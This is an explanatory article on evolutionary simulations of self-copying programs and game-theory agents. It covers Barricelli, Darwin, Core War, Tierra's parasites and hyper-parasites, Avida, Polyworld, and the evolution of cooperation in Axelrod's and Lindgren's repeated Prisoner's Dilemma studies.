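# Evolutionary simulations of competing digital agents: cooperation, dominance and the risk of dangerous agents

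## What is an evolutionary simulation of competing agents?

In an evolutionary simulation of competing agents, a computer runs a population of small programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for a scarce resource, usually memory or processor time. Other simulations use virtual creatures that inherit a neural network or a list of numbers. Nobody has to specify what the agents should become, because variants that leave more copies grow more common. After thousands of generations, the population may be full of programs that no person wrote. Researchers run these simulations to see whether one type takes over, whether several types coexist, and whether selfish agents come to cooperate.

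The idea is about as old as the modern computer. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, traces it to the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann began to work out how a machine could build a copy of itself and pass its mutations on to the copy. The simulations appeal to biologists largely because they are fast. In *Avida*, a chapter on the widely used simulation software of that name, Ofria and Wilke estimated that an ordinary desktop computer could take 10,000 digital organisms through 20,000 generations in a day, while a similar experiment with bacteria had taken more than ten years.

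Ofria and Wilke, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, say that evolution requires three things: replication, variation, and differences in fitness, which here means the rate at which a type leaves descendants. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) point out in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* that the computer viruses of the 1980s spread very well from machine to machine but did not evolve.

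### One generation in a minimal world

Avida with most of its options switched off is a good minimal world. It has a fixed number of cells, each with room for one program. The program's list of instructions is its genotype, and what it does when it runs is its phenotype. The simulator executes one instruction in each cell in turn, then starts again, so every program gets the same amount of processor time.

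A program reproduces by copying itself. It requests extra memory, reads its own code, writes each instruction into the new space, and finally issues a command that splits off the copy as a separate program. A program with a broken copying routine has no offspring, because nothing else in the simulation will copy it.

Avida's copy command is designed to sometimes write a random instruction instead of the correct one, with a probability that the experimenter chooses. Any sequence of instructions is a valid program in Avida's language, so the result always runs, though it may do nothing useful. A faulty copying routine can also skip a stretch of code or copy it twice. Most mutations are harmful or make no difference, but a few help.

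Suppose the original program has 80 instructions and spends ten processor steps copying each one, or 800 steps per offspring. A copying error then deletes 20 instructions that served no purpose, so the shorter program needs only 600 steps. It makes four copies in the time the original makes three, and its descendants inherit the same advantage.

The cells eventually fill up, and each newborn program then replaces the occupant of a cell. In Avida's default setting, programs die only by being replaced. According to Ofria and Wilke, if the simulator picks the cell at random, about half of all programs are replaced before they produce any offspring, so a promising mutant can easily be lost by chance. *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, an Avida study, identifies this random replacement as a source of genetic drift, which means changes in a population that come from chance alone.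 If the simulator instead replaces the oldest program in the neighbourhood, each new program has roughly equal time to reproduce, and evolution goes faster.

### Who decides what counts as fit?

Most engineers who use evolution instead use a genetic algorithm, which Ofria and Wilke reduce to five steps. The computer creates random candidate solutions, scores each one, selects a subset mainly by score, alters the selected ones by random changes or by recombining their parts, and returns to the scoring step until a solution is good enough. Fitness is explicit here because a person defines the goal in advance. The computer artist Karl Sims evolved swimming and walking creatures this way in the 1990s, scoring them on tasks such as moving forward or following a target.

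The minimal world above has no score. Fitness is implicit, and the only way to measure it is to let a program run and count its descendants. The biologist Thomas Ray argued for this approach when he introduced Tierra, an early world of self-copying programs. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) wrote that selection by criteria a designer has fixed "can never be as creative as natural selection", because the organisms cannot find ways of exploiting one another that the designer never thought of.

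The contrast is real, but it is one of degree. Avida's usual settings fall between the two extremes. Programs copy themselves, and those that also carry out certain logical operations receive extra processor time, so the experimenter rewards particular skills without ranking programs directly. Even a designer who rewards no particular skills still sets the rules of the world. Taylor observes that a program in Tierra copies its own instructions while the system automatically supplies its registers and the rest of its virtual processor, so those parts can never evolve in a way the designer did not provide for. Tierran programs could read and run a neighbour's code only because the language had instructions that made this possible. So when a researcher reports that a behaviour arose spontaneously, it is worth asking what the rules already made easy.

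### Evolution, learning and mere interaction

Agents in many of these worlds also learn, which means they change within their own lifetimes. A creature with a neural network, for example, may adjust its connections after every meal or fight. Evolution instead changes what the population inherits. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), which trains neural networks with both evolution and learning, makes the same distinction. In that study, what an individual learns does not directly change the information it passes on, and affects evolution only through the number of offspring it leaves.

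That indirect effect can be large. If food is behind a latch, agents that quickly learn to lift the latch eat more and reproduce more. Any descendants born with part of the skill spend less time learning the rest. After many generations the skill may be largely inborn, although parents never passed on what they learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026), an experiment with evolved chess players, notes that learning does not change the genome but "changes which genomes are selected". Learning can also slow evolution, depending on how stable the environment is. If every agent can learn to lift the latch quickly, those born with the skill have little advantage.

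In software, a programmer can also write what the parent learned into the child. This is called Lamarckian inheritance, after the pre-Darwinian naturalist Lamarck. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which applies evolutionary theory to AI agents, isolates this kind of inheritance to see how it changes the speed of adaptation. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026) gives its agents separate tables for inherited and lifetime knowledge, so that the experimenter can stop writes to the inherited table while the agents keep learning. Whether children inherit what their parents learned is a practical question for trained programs, because copying a network after training is no harder than copying it before.

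Agents can interact without learning or evolving. In the 1980s game Core War, programmers wrote small programs that fought inside a shared memory, and a program won by shutting down all of its competitors' processes. The most successful programs copied themselves so that some copies would survive an attack. But Ofria and Wilke note that the original game could not produce evolution, because its programs could not become more diverse. Likewise, a group of agents that trade, bargain or fight has not evolved if its code is the same at the end.

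### The arithmetic of selection

A short equation describes how selection shifts a population. Let xᵢ be the share of type i, fᵢ its fitness, and φ the average fitness of the whole population. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − φ)

The left side is the rate at which type i's share changes. The share grows if the type does better than average and shrinks if it does worse, but a tiny share changes slowly at first, however good the type is. This is the replicator equation, which dates to 1978 work by Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a version that also divides the right side by φ. As long as average fitness is positive, this affects the speed of change but not its direction.

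When generations are separate, the rule is simpler. A type's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. If type A makes up 10% of a population and its members leave three offspring each, while type B makes up 90% and its members leave two each, the average fitness is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1. In the next generation, A's share is 0.1 × 3 / 2.1, about 14.3%, and B's is about 85.7%. The ratio of A to B grows by half every generation, so A has a majority after six generations and more than 99% after seventeen.

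The equation omits mutation, so a type that starts with no members never appears. It assumes a population so large that chance effects average out, which is untrue of a world with a few thousand cells. It also assumes a well-mixed population, in which any agent is equally likely to meet any other.

### A game in which the winners end up poorer

Types A and B had fixed fitness. In most of the interesting cases an agent's fitness depends on who else is around, and the standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, neither knowing the other's choice. In the one-shot version they play once and never meet again. The usual payoffs are these:

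| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both defect, they get only 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

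Suppose a well-mixed population starts with half cooperators and half defectors, and agents leave offspring in proportion to their payoff. A cooperator earns 1.5 on average and a defector earns 3. The population average is 2.25, so the rule above cuts the cooperators' share from 50% to 33%. One generation later it is below 18%. Defectors keep spreading until almost no cooperators are left, and the average payoff falls from 2.25 towards 1. Selection favours agents that do better than their neighbours, and this can lower the average payoff for the whole population. Much of the research on cooperation in these simulations is aimed at finding conditions that change this outcome.

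Other payoffs can let competing behaviours coexist, as in the Hawk–Dove game, where two animals contest a prize. Hawks fight until one animal is injured, while doves retreat from hawks and share the prize with other doves. If an injury lowers fitness by more than the prize raises it, hawks do well when rare and badly when common, an effect called frequency dependence. When the loss from injury is twice the gain from the prize, the population balances at half hawk and half dove.

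### Three meanings of "dominance"

People who ask whether one agent will dominate a simulated world may mean any of three outcomes, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

In the literature, "dominance" most often means takeover, the spread of one type until it makes up all or nearly all of the population. Full takeover is called fixation. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* describes what usually happens in Avida, where the organism that copies itself fastest under the current conditions comes to dominate and one genotype replaces another. However, Ofria and Wilke use "dominant genotype" for whichever genotype is most abundant at the moment, which may be far short of a takeover.

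Runs converge when an experimenter starts the same world many times and similar behaviour evolves each time. Fortuna and colleagues count such replays among the main advantages of digital evolution, since nobody can rerun the history of life on Earth. Every run can end in a takeover, but with a different winner each time. Ofria and Wilke report that replicate Avida populations always settle on different local optima, meaning programs that no small change would improve. There are too many possible programs to search them all, since 26 possible instructions at each of 100 positions give more than 10¹⁴¹ genotypes. Two runs with different code may still behave alike, so it matters whether researchers compared the code or the behaviour.

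A takeover by one genotype differs from control by one individual agent, the outcome that worries people most. When a genotype has filled an Avida world, thousands of near-identical programs go on displacing one another. Each occupies a single cell, and the next birth may erase it. No program commands the others or holds their resources. Core War came closer to individual control because a program had to eliminate every rival to win, but its best programs won by multiplying. For one individual to control a world, the rules would have to let an agent accumulate resources, keep them, and use them to shut others out.

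### Does the novelty ever run out?

Many builders of these worlds have hoped for open-ended evolution, not just a winner. Open-ended evolution keeps producing new and often more complex forms, as life on Earth seems to have done for about four billion years.

Researchers disagree about how to tell whether a world is open-ended. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) report that a workshop at York found no single simple test and concluded that there are several kinds of open-endedness, and that a single system may show more than one. Their own revised list specifies "interesting" new entities, though they admit the word is vague and subjective. The word is hard to drop because one simple model in their survey keeps producing new entities endlessly, but these are statistically so alike that few people would call the result creative.

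Whether Tierra counts as open-ended depends on the definition. Ray described it as open-ended in 1991, meaning that it evolved structures and processes its creator had not designed or foreseen. Taylor looked for a lasting drive towards diversity and complexity, and judged that neither Tierra nor any other world he reviewed had achieved it. In each run of Tierra, there eventually came a point after which the only new variants made no difference to survival.

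## What happened in the first worlds of competing programs?

The earliest of these worlds stopped evolving within a few hundred generations. The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli ran it in the spring of 1953 on the computer of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey. He published the results in Italian the next year, and they appeared in English as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (2026). His agents were whole numbers in a row of squares. He wanted to find out whether reproduction, mutation and selection are enough to start an evolutionary process like the one in biology.

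### Barricelli's numbers

A later paper, Barricelli's *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), starts with a simple rule. Each number stays where it is and puts a copy of itself as many squares away as its value, to the right if it is positive and to the left if it is negative. When two numbers land on the same square, they combine into a new number, which counts as a mutation. The numbers reproduce, mutate and compete for squares, and some spread by displacing others. But they never become more than single numbers, so Barricelli concluded that evolution needs something more.

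He thought the ingredient was symbiosis, an association in which each member depends on the others, so he changed the rule so that no number could reproduce alone. Now a number moves instead of copying itself. It gains a second copy only if the square it lands on held a different number one generation earlier, and the value of that other number determines where the second copy goes. Suppose a 3 is in square 10 and a 1 is in square 13, with nothing else nearby. The 3 moves to square 13. Because that square held a 1, a second 3 appears one square to the right of where the first 3 started, in square 11.

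Under this rule the numbers form groups. In one trial without mutation, a scattering of 5s, 1s and −3s settled within a few generations into a repeating pattern of eight squares (5, −3, 1, −3, empty, −3, 1, empty), which then reproduced as a unit. Barricelli called such a pattern a symbioorganism. He argued that grouping provides the variety evolution needs, because a group of n two-state genes has 2ⁿ possible forms, while a single gene has only two.

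Parasites also appeared. One pattern lost its numbers one by one when Barricelli placed it alone in a row, but beside another pattern it reproduced normally and gradually destroyed its host. Barricelli had not written a rule for parasites, although the rule that made every number depend on its neighbours made them possible.

The Princeton computer had space for a row of 512 numbers, and a single primitive pattern usually filled it within a few hundred generations. Identical patterns fit together without colliding, and since only collisions caused mutations, nothing new could arise. When Barricelli tried other mutation rules, a different pattern often took over and evolution stopped again. Some rules led instead to permanent disorder, apparently because a parasite had outlived its last host and then died out.

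Barricelli got past the problem by making the world less uniform. He applied different mutation rules to different stretches of the row, ran several rows in parallel with slightly different rules, and swapped segments between them every 200 or 500 generations. In some of these runs, the patterns kept evolving for thousands of generations. To test whether they had improved, he put a pattern from generation 5,000 in the same row as one of the same type from generation 1,800. The later pattern filled the row within 24 generations.

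Even so, one type occupied all the parallel rows by the end. Barricelli pointed out that anyone who saw only the last generation might have thought everything descended from a single lucky organism, when many unrelated ones had arisen and the later, stronger types had wiped them out. He also admitted that he did not understand why his method worked. With other combinations of rules, it was more likely to fail than to succeed.

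Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, reran Barricelli's worlds and extended them to two dimensions. They also describe a later experiment of his in which two patterns competing for the same place played a simple board game called TacTix. Each pattern's numbers were read as its strategy, and the winner reproduced. The patterns became better players. Barricelli had added an explicit test of fitness to a world where patterns had previously only needed to survive.

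### Darwin and Core War

The next competitors were working programs instead of numbers. In August 1961 Victor Vyssotsky, a programmer at Bell Laboratories, proposed a game in which programs fought for space in the memory of an IBM 7090 computer. His colleague Douglas McIlroy wrote the software that night. Bell Laboratories' *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971) reproduces the original rules and a letter from the inventors.

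Each player wrote a species of program, and many copies of each went into a shared area of memory that usually had 10,000 locations. Only one program ran at a time. It could use an umpire program to probe a location and find out which program occupied it, then kill the occupant or claim free space for a copy of itself. Each species could protect up to 20 of its own locations. If a program probed a protected location, control of the computer passed to the program there. A player won by wiping out all the other species.

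Simple programs did well in the early rounds. McIlroy wrote one only 15 locations long that could probe and kill but not reproduce. With a limit of 20 protected locations it would have been invulnerable, so the players had to lower the limit, but it still won a few rounds.

A couple of weeks later another colleague, Robert Morris, ended the game with a program of 44 locations. When it found the edge of an enemy program, it probed a small number of locations further in. It used the same distance on the next enemy if the attack succeeded, and tried a different one if it hit a protected location. Each new copy started with a distance that had already worked, an example of Lamarckian inheritance.

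Morris's design won because every member of an enemy species protected the same locations, so one successful attack revealed a weakness they all shared. But when the players matched several of Morris's species, each with different protection, against one another, the populations sometimes rose and fell in turn. A species that grew by displacing a second became vulnerable to a third.

The rules describe Darwin as a game of survival "and (hopefully) evolution". The programs reproduced, but their copies did not mutate. New designs came from the players, who had to show one another their code after every round and could then rewrite their own.

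In 1984 the computer scientist A. K. Dewdney described an updated version, which he called Core War. It has no umpire that players must consult and no protected locations. Two programs start at random places, at least 1,000 addresses apart, in a circular memory of 8,000 addresses. They take turns executing one instruction each. A program loses when the computer cannot execute its next instruction. If both are still running when time is up, the battle is a draw.

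Players write their programs in Redcode, a small language made for the game. *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a study that has language models write Core War programs, explains that the memory does not distinguish code from data, so any program can read, overwrite or execute anything in it. One of Dewdney's examples, Dwarf, has four instructions and writes a zero to every fifth address. A zero is not an executable instruction, so a program that tries to execute one loses. Dwarf never overwrites itself, because the number of addresses, 8,000, is a multiple of five.

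An even simpler program, Imp, is a single instruction that copies itself to the next address and then runs there. If Imp reaches Dwarf before one of Dwarf's zeros hits it, Imp will probably overwrite Dwarf's code. Dwarf's next jump then lands on a copy of Imp's instruction, so Dwarf's share of processor time goes to running a second Imp, and the battle ends in a draw.

### Why Coreworld's populations collapsed

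In 1989 Steen Rasmussen, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, added mutation to Core War. He filled a simulated memory with self-copying Redcode programs, gave them virtual processors, and let errors occur. *Coreevolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) presented the project as a study of cooperative structures in a "computational chemistry", in which instructions served as molecules.

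Later researchers saw Rasmussen's experiment mainly as an attempt that nearly succeeded. Fortuna and colleagues say that he observed some interesting evolution, but that mutations produced too many unstable programs for proper experiments. According to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, the programs inevitably overwrote their neighbours while trying to copy themselves, and whole populations soon died. Overwriting a neighbour is how a player wins Core War, but in a world meant to run for thousands of generations, it destroys the information that selection has built up.

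The programs' language, Redcode, made matters worse because a random change to an instruction seldom produces anything useful. Redcode has about ten types of instruction, but most of them carry numbers that refer to memory addresses. Thomas Ray calculated that, with those numbers included, the language has about 10¹¹ different instructions. He called ordinary machine languages "brittle" because almost any mutation breaks the program.

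### How Tierra works

Ray's own world, Tierra, dealt with both problems. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1992) describes a block of memory, the "soup", with room for about 60,000 instructions. The programs in it run on a computer simulated in software, which Ray chose partly for safety.

The virtual computer's language has 32 instructions, each five bits long, and none of them contains an address or any other number. Five bits have exactly 32 combinations, so flipping any bit turns one valid instruction into another.

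Without addresses, a program needs another way to refer to its own parts. Ray borrowed one from biology, where molecules find their partners by shape rather than position. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing and serve as the digits 0 and 1 in short labels called templates. A jump instruction followed by 0001 makes the system search in both directions for the nearest 1110, the complementary pattern, and continue from there. A program can therefore work anywhere in the soup. The search can also go past the program's own boundary, which turned out to be the most important feature of the design.

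In Tierra, programs cannot overwrite each other's memory, so they cannot destroy each other the way programs in Coreworld did. They can still read each other's memory and run the code in it. Ray compared this arrangement to the semi-permeable membrane around a living cell.

Two parts of the operating system control when programs run and when they die. The slicer gives each program its own virtual processor and lets the programs take turns running for a short time. The reaper starts to kill programs when the soup is about 80% full. New programs join the bottom of its queue, and it always kills the program at the top. A program moves up the queue when it makes errors and down when it succeeds at certain difficult instructions, but almost every program eventually reaches the top as it ages. The reaper frees a dead program's memory without erasing the code, so fragments of it remain in the soup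 until something overwrites them.

Mutations come from three sources. The system flips about one random bit in the soup for every 10,000 instructions it executes, so even a program that avoids the reaper will eventually mutate to death. It also flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. Finally, instructions occasionally misfire, so an instruction to add one may add two or nothing.

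Ray started each run with a single 80-instruction program, the ancestor, which he had originally written to debug the simulator. The ancestor finds the templates that mark its beginning (1111) and end (1110), subtracts one address from the other to get its size, and requests a block of memory that large. Then it calls its copying routine, labelled 1100, and copies itself one instruction at a time. Finally, it gives the copy its own processor. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813. After about 400,000 instructions, the soup holds about 375 programs and the reaper starts killing programs.

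### The arms race in Tierra

A single flipped bit can cause the first important event. The ancestor's instruction number 42 is the third digit of the label 1100. If it changes from 0 to 1, the label becomes 1110, which marks the end of the program. When the mutant measures itself, it stops at this false end and calculates its length as 45 instructions. It then copies only those 45 instructions into its offspring, which therefore lacks the copying routine.

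This offspring cannot reproduce alone. But when it calls for the copying routine, the system searches the surrounding soup, usually up to a limit of 200 to 400 instructions, and finds the routine in a complete program nearby. The short program then uses its own processor to run its neighbour's code. Ray called it a parasite. It copies only 45 instructions instead of 80, so it reproduces faster than its host wherever the rules favour small programs. It takes none of the host's processor time and harms the host only by competing for space.

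Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They could not take over, because a parasite out of reach of any host makes errors, moves up the reaper's queue and dies. When Ray put the 45-instruction parasite and the ancestor together in a soup without mutation, the two populations rose and fell in a stable cycle.

Some hosts with 79 instructions then proved resistant to parasites. When Ray placed one parasite between two of these hosts, it reproduced a little at first but soon disappeared. In freely evolving soups, 79-instruction programs sometimes dominated for long periods, during which parasites kept appearing but failed to spread.

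Occasionally a parasite with 51 instructions overcame the hosts' resistance. The one Ray tested was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with one instruction replaced by seven of unknown origin, and it could coexist with the resistant hosts in a stable cycle. Fourteen other 51-instruction programs could not invade the same hosts, so length alone did not explain its success. Ray inferred both the resistance and the parasite's ability to overcome it from which programs survived, without tracing how either worked.

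Hosts then evolved that exploited the parasites. Ray examined one of these hyper-parasites, which had 80 instructions and differed from the ancestor in 19 of them. Two of these changes let it take over a parasite's processor. In the ancestor, the copying routine ends by returning to whatever code called it, so a parasite's processor goes back to the parasite. In the hyper-parasite, the routine jumps into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction cycle and keeps the processor there. The hyper-parasite also measures itself again after every copy, which loads its own location and size into the parasite's processor, so that processor then makes copies of the hyper-parasite. The hyper-parasite evolved this ability, unlike Imp, a human-written program that had done something similar to Dwarf in Core War.

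The parasites went extinct, and the soup filled with closely related hyper-parasites. Programs of 61 instructions then came to dominate. Ray called them social because they could reproduce only in groups. To return to its beginning, a social program jumps to a template at the end of its code. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the jump lands in that neighbour's tail, and execution continues from there into the first program's beginning. Without such a neighbour, the jump fails and the program cannot reproduce.

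Uniformity had to come before sociality because a program that relied on finding the right template next door would usually leave no offspring in a mixed soup, where the neighbour was often a parasite or a host with a different layout. After the hyper-parasites had removed the parasites, the neighbour was probably a relative with the same template in the same place. Ray gave a biological explanation, writing that high genetic relationship between individuals supports the evolution of sociality. The two explanations are compatible, but the mechanical one is easier to check from the code. Ray observed the order of events but did not run a separate experiment that varied only uniformity.

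The arrangement seems to have been advantageous because it allowed programs to be shorter. The social programs were 24% shorter than the ancestor, partly because they had cut their templates from four digits to three. Three digits allow only eight different labels, and using a neighbour's label helped the programs to manage with so few. A program loses very little when a neighbour jumps into its code, because the neighbour runs that code on its own processor. Social cooperation in Tierra was therefore much easier than cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

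The groups could still be exploited. Programs of only 27 instructions settled between the members of a group and captured the processors passing from one to the next. Ray called these cheaters hyper-hyper-parasites. The whole sequence, from the ancestor to the cheaters, took about a billion executed instructions.

Meanwhile the programs got better at simply copying themselves. The shortest that could reproduce on its own had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor steps per copy, against the ancestor's 839. Other runs with identical settings got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, however long Ray let them continue. At the end of a run of fifteen billion instructions, he found a program that had "unrolled the loop", a trick human programmers also use. After copying each instruction, the ancestor checks whether it has finished. This descendant copied three instructions before each check, and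 was only 36 instructions long despite its more complicated routine.

### What Avida and Polyworld changed

Tierra's parasites depended on a shared memory. In 1993 Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown, then at the California Institute of Technology, built Avida, in which every program has a private memory that its neighbours cannot run. An Avida program that loses its copying routine cannot use a neighbour's, so the first step of Tierra's arms race is impossible. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017), an Avida study, describes the cells as a grid whose opposite edges join.

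Avida's makers instead wanted to know whether evolution could build complex abilities, which is why programs get the extra processor time for logical operations. Each program receives random binary numbers as input, and its language includes only one logical operation, NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Any other logical operation can be built from NANDs, but a program has to evolve the right combination. The extra processor time can more than make up for the additional time needed to copy the longer code.

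Parasites evolved by accident in Tierra, but researchers later added them to Avida deliberately. Fortuna and colleagues describe parasites that live inside a host program and use up its processor time, whereas Tierra's parasites used their own processors. The experimenter decides how infection works in Avida. A parasite can infect a host only if both perform at least one of the same logical operations, so hosts can escape by evolving a different set. Because of these differences, results about parasites in one world do not necessarily apply to the other. Avida's predators arise partly by design and partly by accident, since the designers supply an instruction that kills a neighbour and ordinary prey acquire it by mutation.

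In Polyworld, which Larry Yaeger built at Apple in the early 1990s, the agents are simple creatures on a flat landscape rather than pieces of self-copying code. Each creature's brain is a neural network that takes in the colours in front of it and controls whether it moves, turns, eats, mates or fights. The creature inherits the network's general wiring from two parents, and the connections then change with experience. Everything it does uses energy, which it gets by eating food, including the bodies of dead creatures.

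In Polyworld, the simulator handles the mechanics of reproduction, so a mutation cannot break them or produce a parasite that borrows another agent's copying routine. In return, agents can evolve behaviour in space, such as approaching food or avoiding an attacker. They could still exploit loopholes in the rules. In one version, Yaeger let parents give birth without using any energy. This led, without his planning it, to a population that mostly stayed in one place, mated and ate its own young.

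### How much was designed in?

Ray correctly said that parasitism, host resistance and cheating were not programmed into Tierra. He wrote the ancestor program, the language and the operating system, and nothing in the system awards points for any of these behaviors.

Several of Ray's choices nevertheless made it easy for the first parasite to evolve. The labels for the copying routine and the end of the program differ by one digit. Programs can search for a template over a distance several times the length of a program, and the rules let them run a neighbour's code. If Tierra had protected memory against execution as well as writing, the 45-instruction mutant would have left no offspring. Ray wrote that the operating system and the instruction set determine which kinds of interaction are possible.

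The programs' tendency to shrink also depended on how the slicer divided processor time. Selection favours short programs when every program gets the same amount, but the experimenter can instead allocate time in proportion to length. In Ray's long runs with that setting, programs stayed between 80 and 89 instructions long until the simulation had executed between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, and then abruptly gave way to programs of about 400 to 800 instructions.

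Barricelli built even more of the result into his world. His rule made reproduction depend on the presence of other numbers, so any lasting population had to contain associations. The rule did not determine which associations would form, or that some would destroy others, as happened in the runs.

The biological vocabulary can make the results sound more lifelike than they are. Barricelli warned readers that his terms stood for mathematical concepts and were never identical to the biological ones. Ray, who trained as an ecologist, noticed that he kept finding ecological patterns in Tierra, and remarked that "what we see is what we know". In *Studying Evolution with Self-Replicating Computer Programs* (1997), Taylor and Hallam urged caution about drawing general theories of evolution from such systems, but saw great value in using them for comparative experiments. Ray could not say which of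 Tierra's features were essential, because it had worked with the first creature and the first language he designed.

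## When does cooperation evolve between selfish strategies?

Unlike the social programs in Tierra, a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives up points it could have gained by defecting. When players meet only once, defectors take over. The result can change if the same two players keep meeting and remember earlier rounds, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later.

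In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players play many rounds with the same payoffs as before. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A strategy is now a rule for choosing each move based on the previous rounds. Two players earn the most together by always cooperating, since taking turns exploiting each other would average only 2.5 points each per round.

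It matters that the players do not know which round is the last. If they know, both do best to defect in that round because they have no future cooperation to protect. Nothing they do in the round before can then change what happens in the last one, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to send in programs for playing this game. Fourteen programs entered the first tournament, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other and against a copy of itself. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

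Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries plus the random program. The entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament, but they did not know how long each match would last. Rapoport resubmitted tit for tat, and it won again.

Tit for tat earned the highest total score without outscoring any opponent in a match. It defects only after the other player has defected, so it can never exploit an opponent more often than the opponent exploits it. It came first because it reached mutual cooperation with so many of the other strategies.

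A program may score well in a tournament by exploiting weak programs that would soon disappear from an evolving population. Axelrod therefore simulated 1,000 generations, without mutation, in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank according to its average score against the current population. The weakest programs died out first. Paul Harrington's program, which had placed eighth in the tournament, spread for a while by exploiting them, then declined once they were gone. Tit for tat finished as the most common strategy.

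The final tournament code is lost, but the entrants' Fortran programs survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the repeats, and Otto Borufsen's entry, which plays much like tit for tat but can break out of cycles of retaliation, won about 31%. Axelrod might therefore have announced a different winner with different random numbers.

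The field also suited tit for tat. On average the programs cooperated 75% of the time, and many entrants had designed theirs to get along with strategies like it. When Knight and colleagues added more than 200 other strategies, for a total of 272, computer-trained strategies took eleven of the top sixteen places. Borufsen's program came sixteenth, ahead of every other original entry. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments of different types and found none that did well in all of them.

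Mistakes are a particular problem for tit for tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection just as the first returns to cooperating, and they take turns exploiting each other until the next mistake. In a long enough match, all four combinations of moves become equally common and each player averages 2.25 points, as if both were tossing coins. When Knight and colleagues gave every move in the second tournament a 1% chance of flipping, average cooperation fell to 65% and Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. They note that the test is a little unfair, since entrants would have prepared for mistakes if the rules had included them.

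### How a few reciprocators can invade

Success among mostly cooperative programs does not explain how cooperation could start in a population of defectors. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, so a match lasts ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 points per round. In a ten-round match between tit for tat and a constant defector, tit for tat earns nothing in the first round and the defector earns 5 points, then both earn 1 point in each of the other nine rounds.

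| Average points per match | Against tit for tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat earns | 30 | 9 |
| A constant defector earns | 14 | 10 |

A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 9 points per match while the defectors earn 10 from each other, so selection removes it. But suppose a few arrive together, and a fraction p of their matches are with one another. They are still so rare that the average defector hardly ever meets them and goes on earning about 10. The newcomers do better than that if

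30p + 9(1 − p) > 10

which simplifies to p > 1/21. The cluster grows if slightly more than one in 21 of its meetings are with its own kind. Biologists use the word assortment for this tendency to meet one's own type more often than chance would allow. Without any assortment, tit for tat would have to make up more than one in 17 of the population before it began to spread.

Defectors cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players by clustering in the same way. They score 14 points per match against tit-for-tat players, who score 30 with each other. Clustering lowers the defectors' average further because they score only 10 against each other. But if the chance of another round falls below two-thirds, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating can invade a population of tit for tat.

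Even with long matches, a population of tit for tat can become vulnerable to defectors. Unconditional cooperators in this population earn the same 30 points per match as tit for tat, so they can become common by chance. A defector that then appears earns 50 points from each unconditional cooperator it meets.

### Lindgren's evolving memories

Axelrod's simulated generations could only change the shares of strategies that people had already written. In 1991 the physicist Kristian Lindgren published a model in which new strategies could evolve and their memories could grow. Each strategy was a list of responses, one for every history it could remember. The first strategies remembered only the opponent's last move, so there were four of them: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat and its opposite.

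A mutation could change one response or double the list so that the strategy remembered one more move. Doubling did not immediately change behaviour, but later mutations could put the extra memory to use. Players also made occasional mistakes.

One strategy or a small group of strategies dominated the populations for long, stable periods, then collapsed abruptly when a new one invaded. Tit for tat and the other short-memory strategies gave way to strategies that also remembered their own last move, and eventually to some that remembered both players' last two moves.

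One of the strategies with a two-move memory was win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov. It repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1. If one of two Pavlov players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating. However, Pavlov treats a deliberate defector just as leniently. The defector earns 5 points and then 1, the same total as from two rounds of cooperation.

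The successful strategies with a four-move memory respond to a defection with two rounds of mutual defection before returning to cooperation. A player who defects on purpose earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points over three rounds, instead of the 9 points from cooperating throughout. These strategies can therefore restore cooperation after an accidental defection while making deliberate defection unprofitable.

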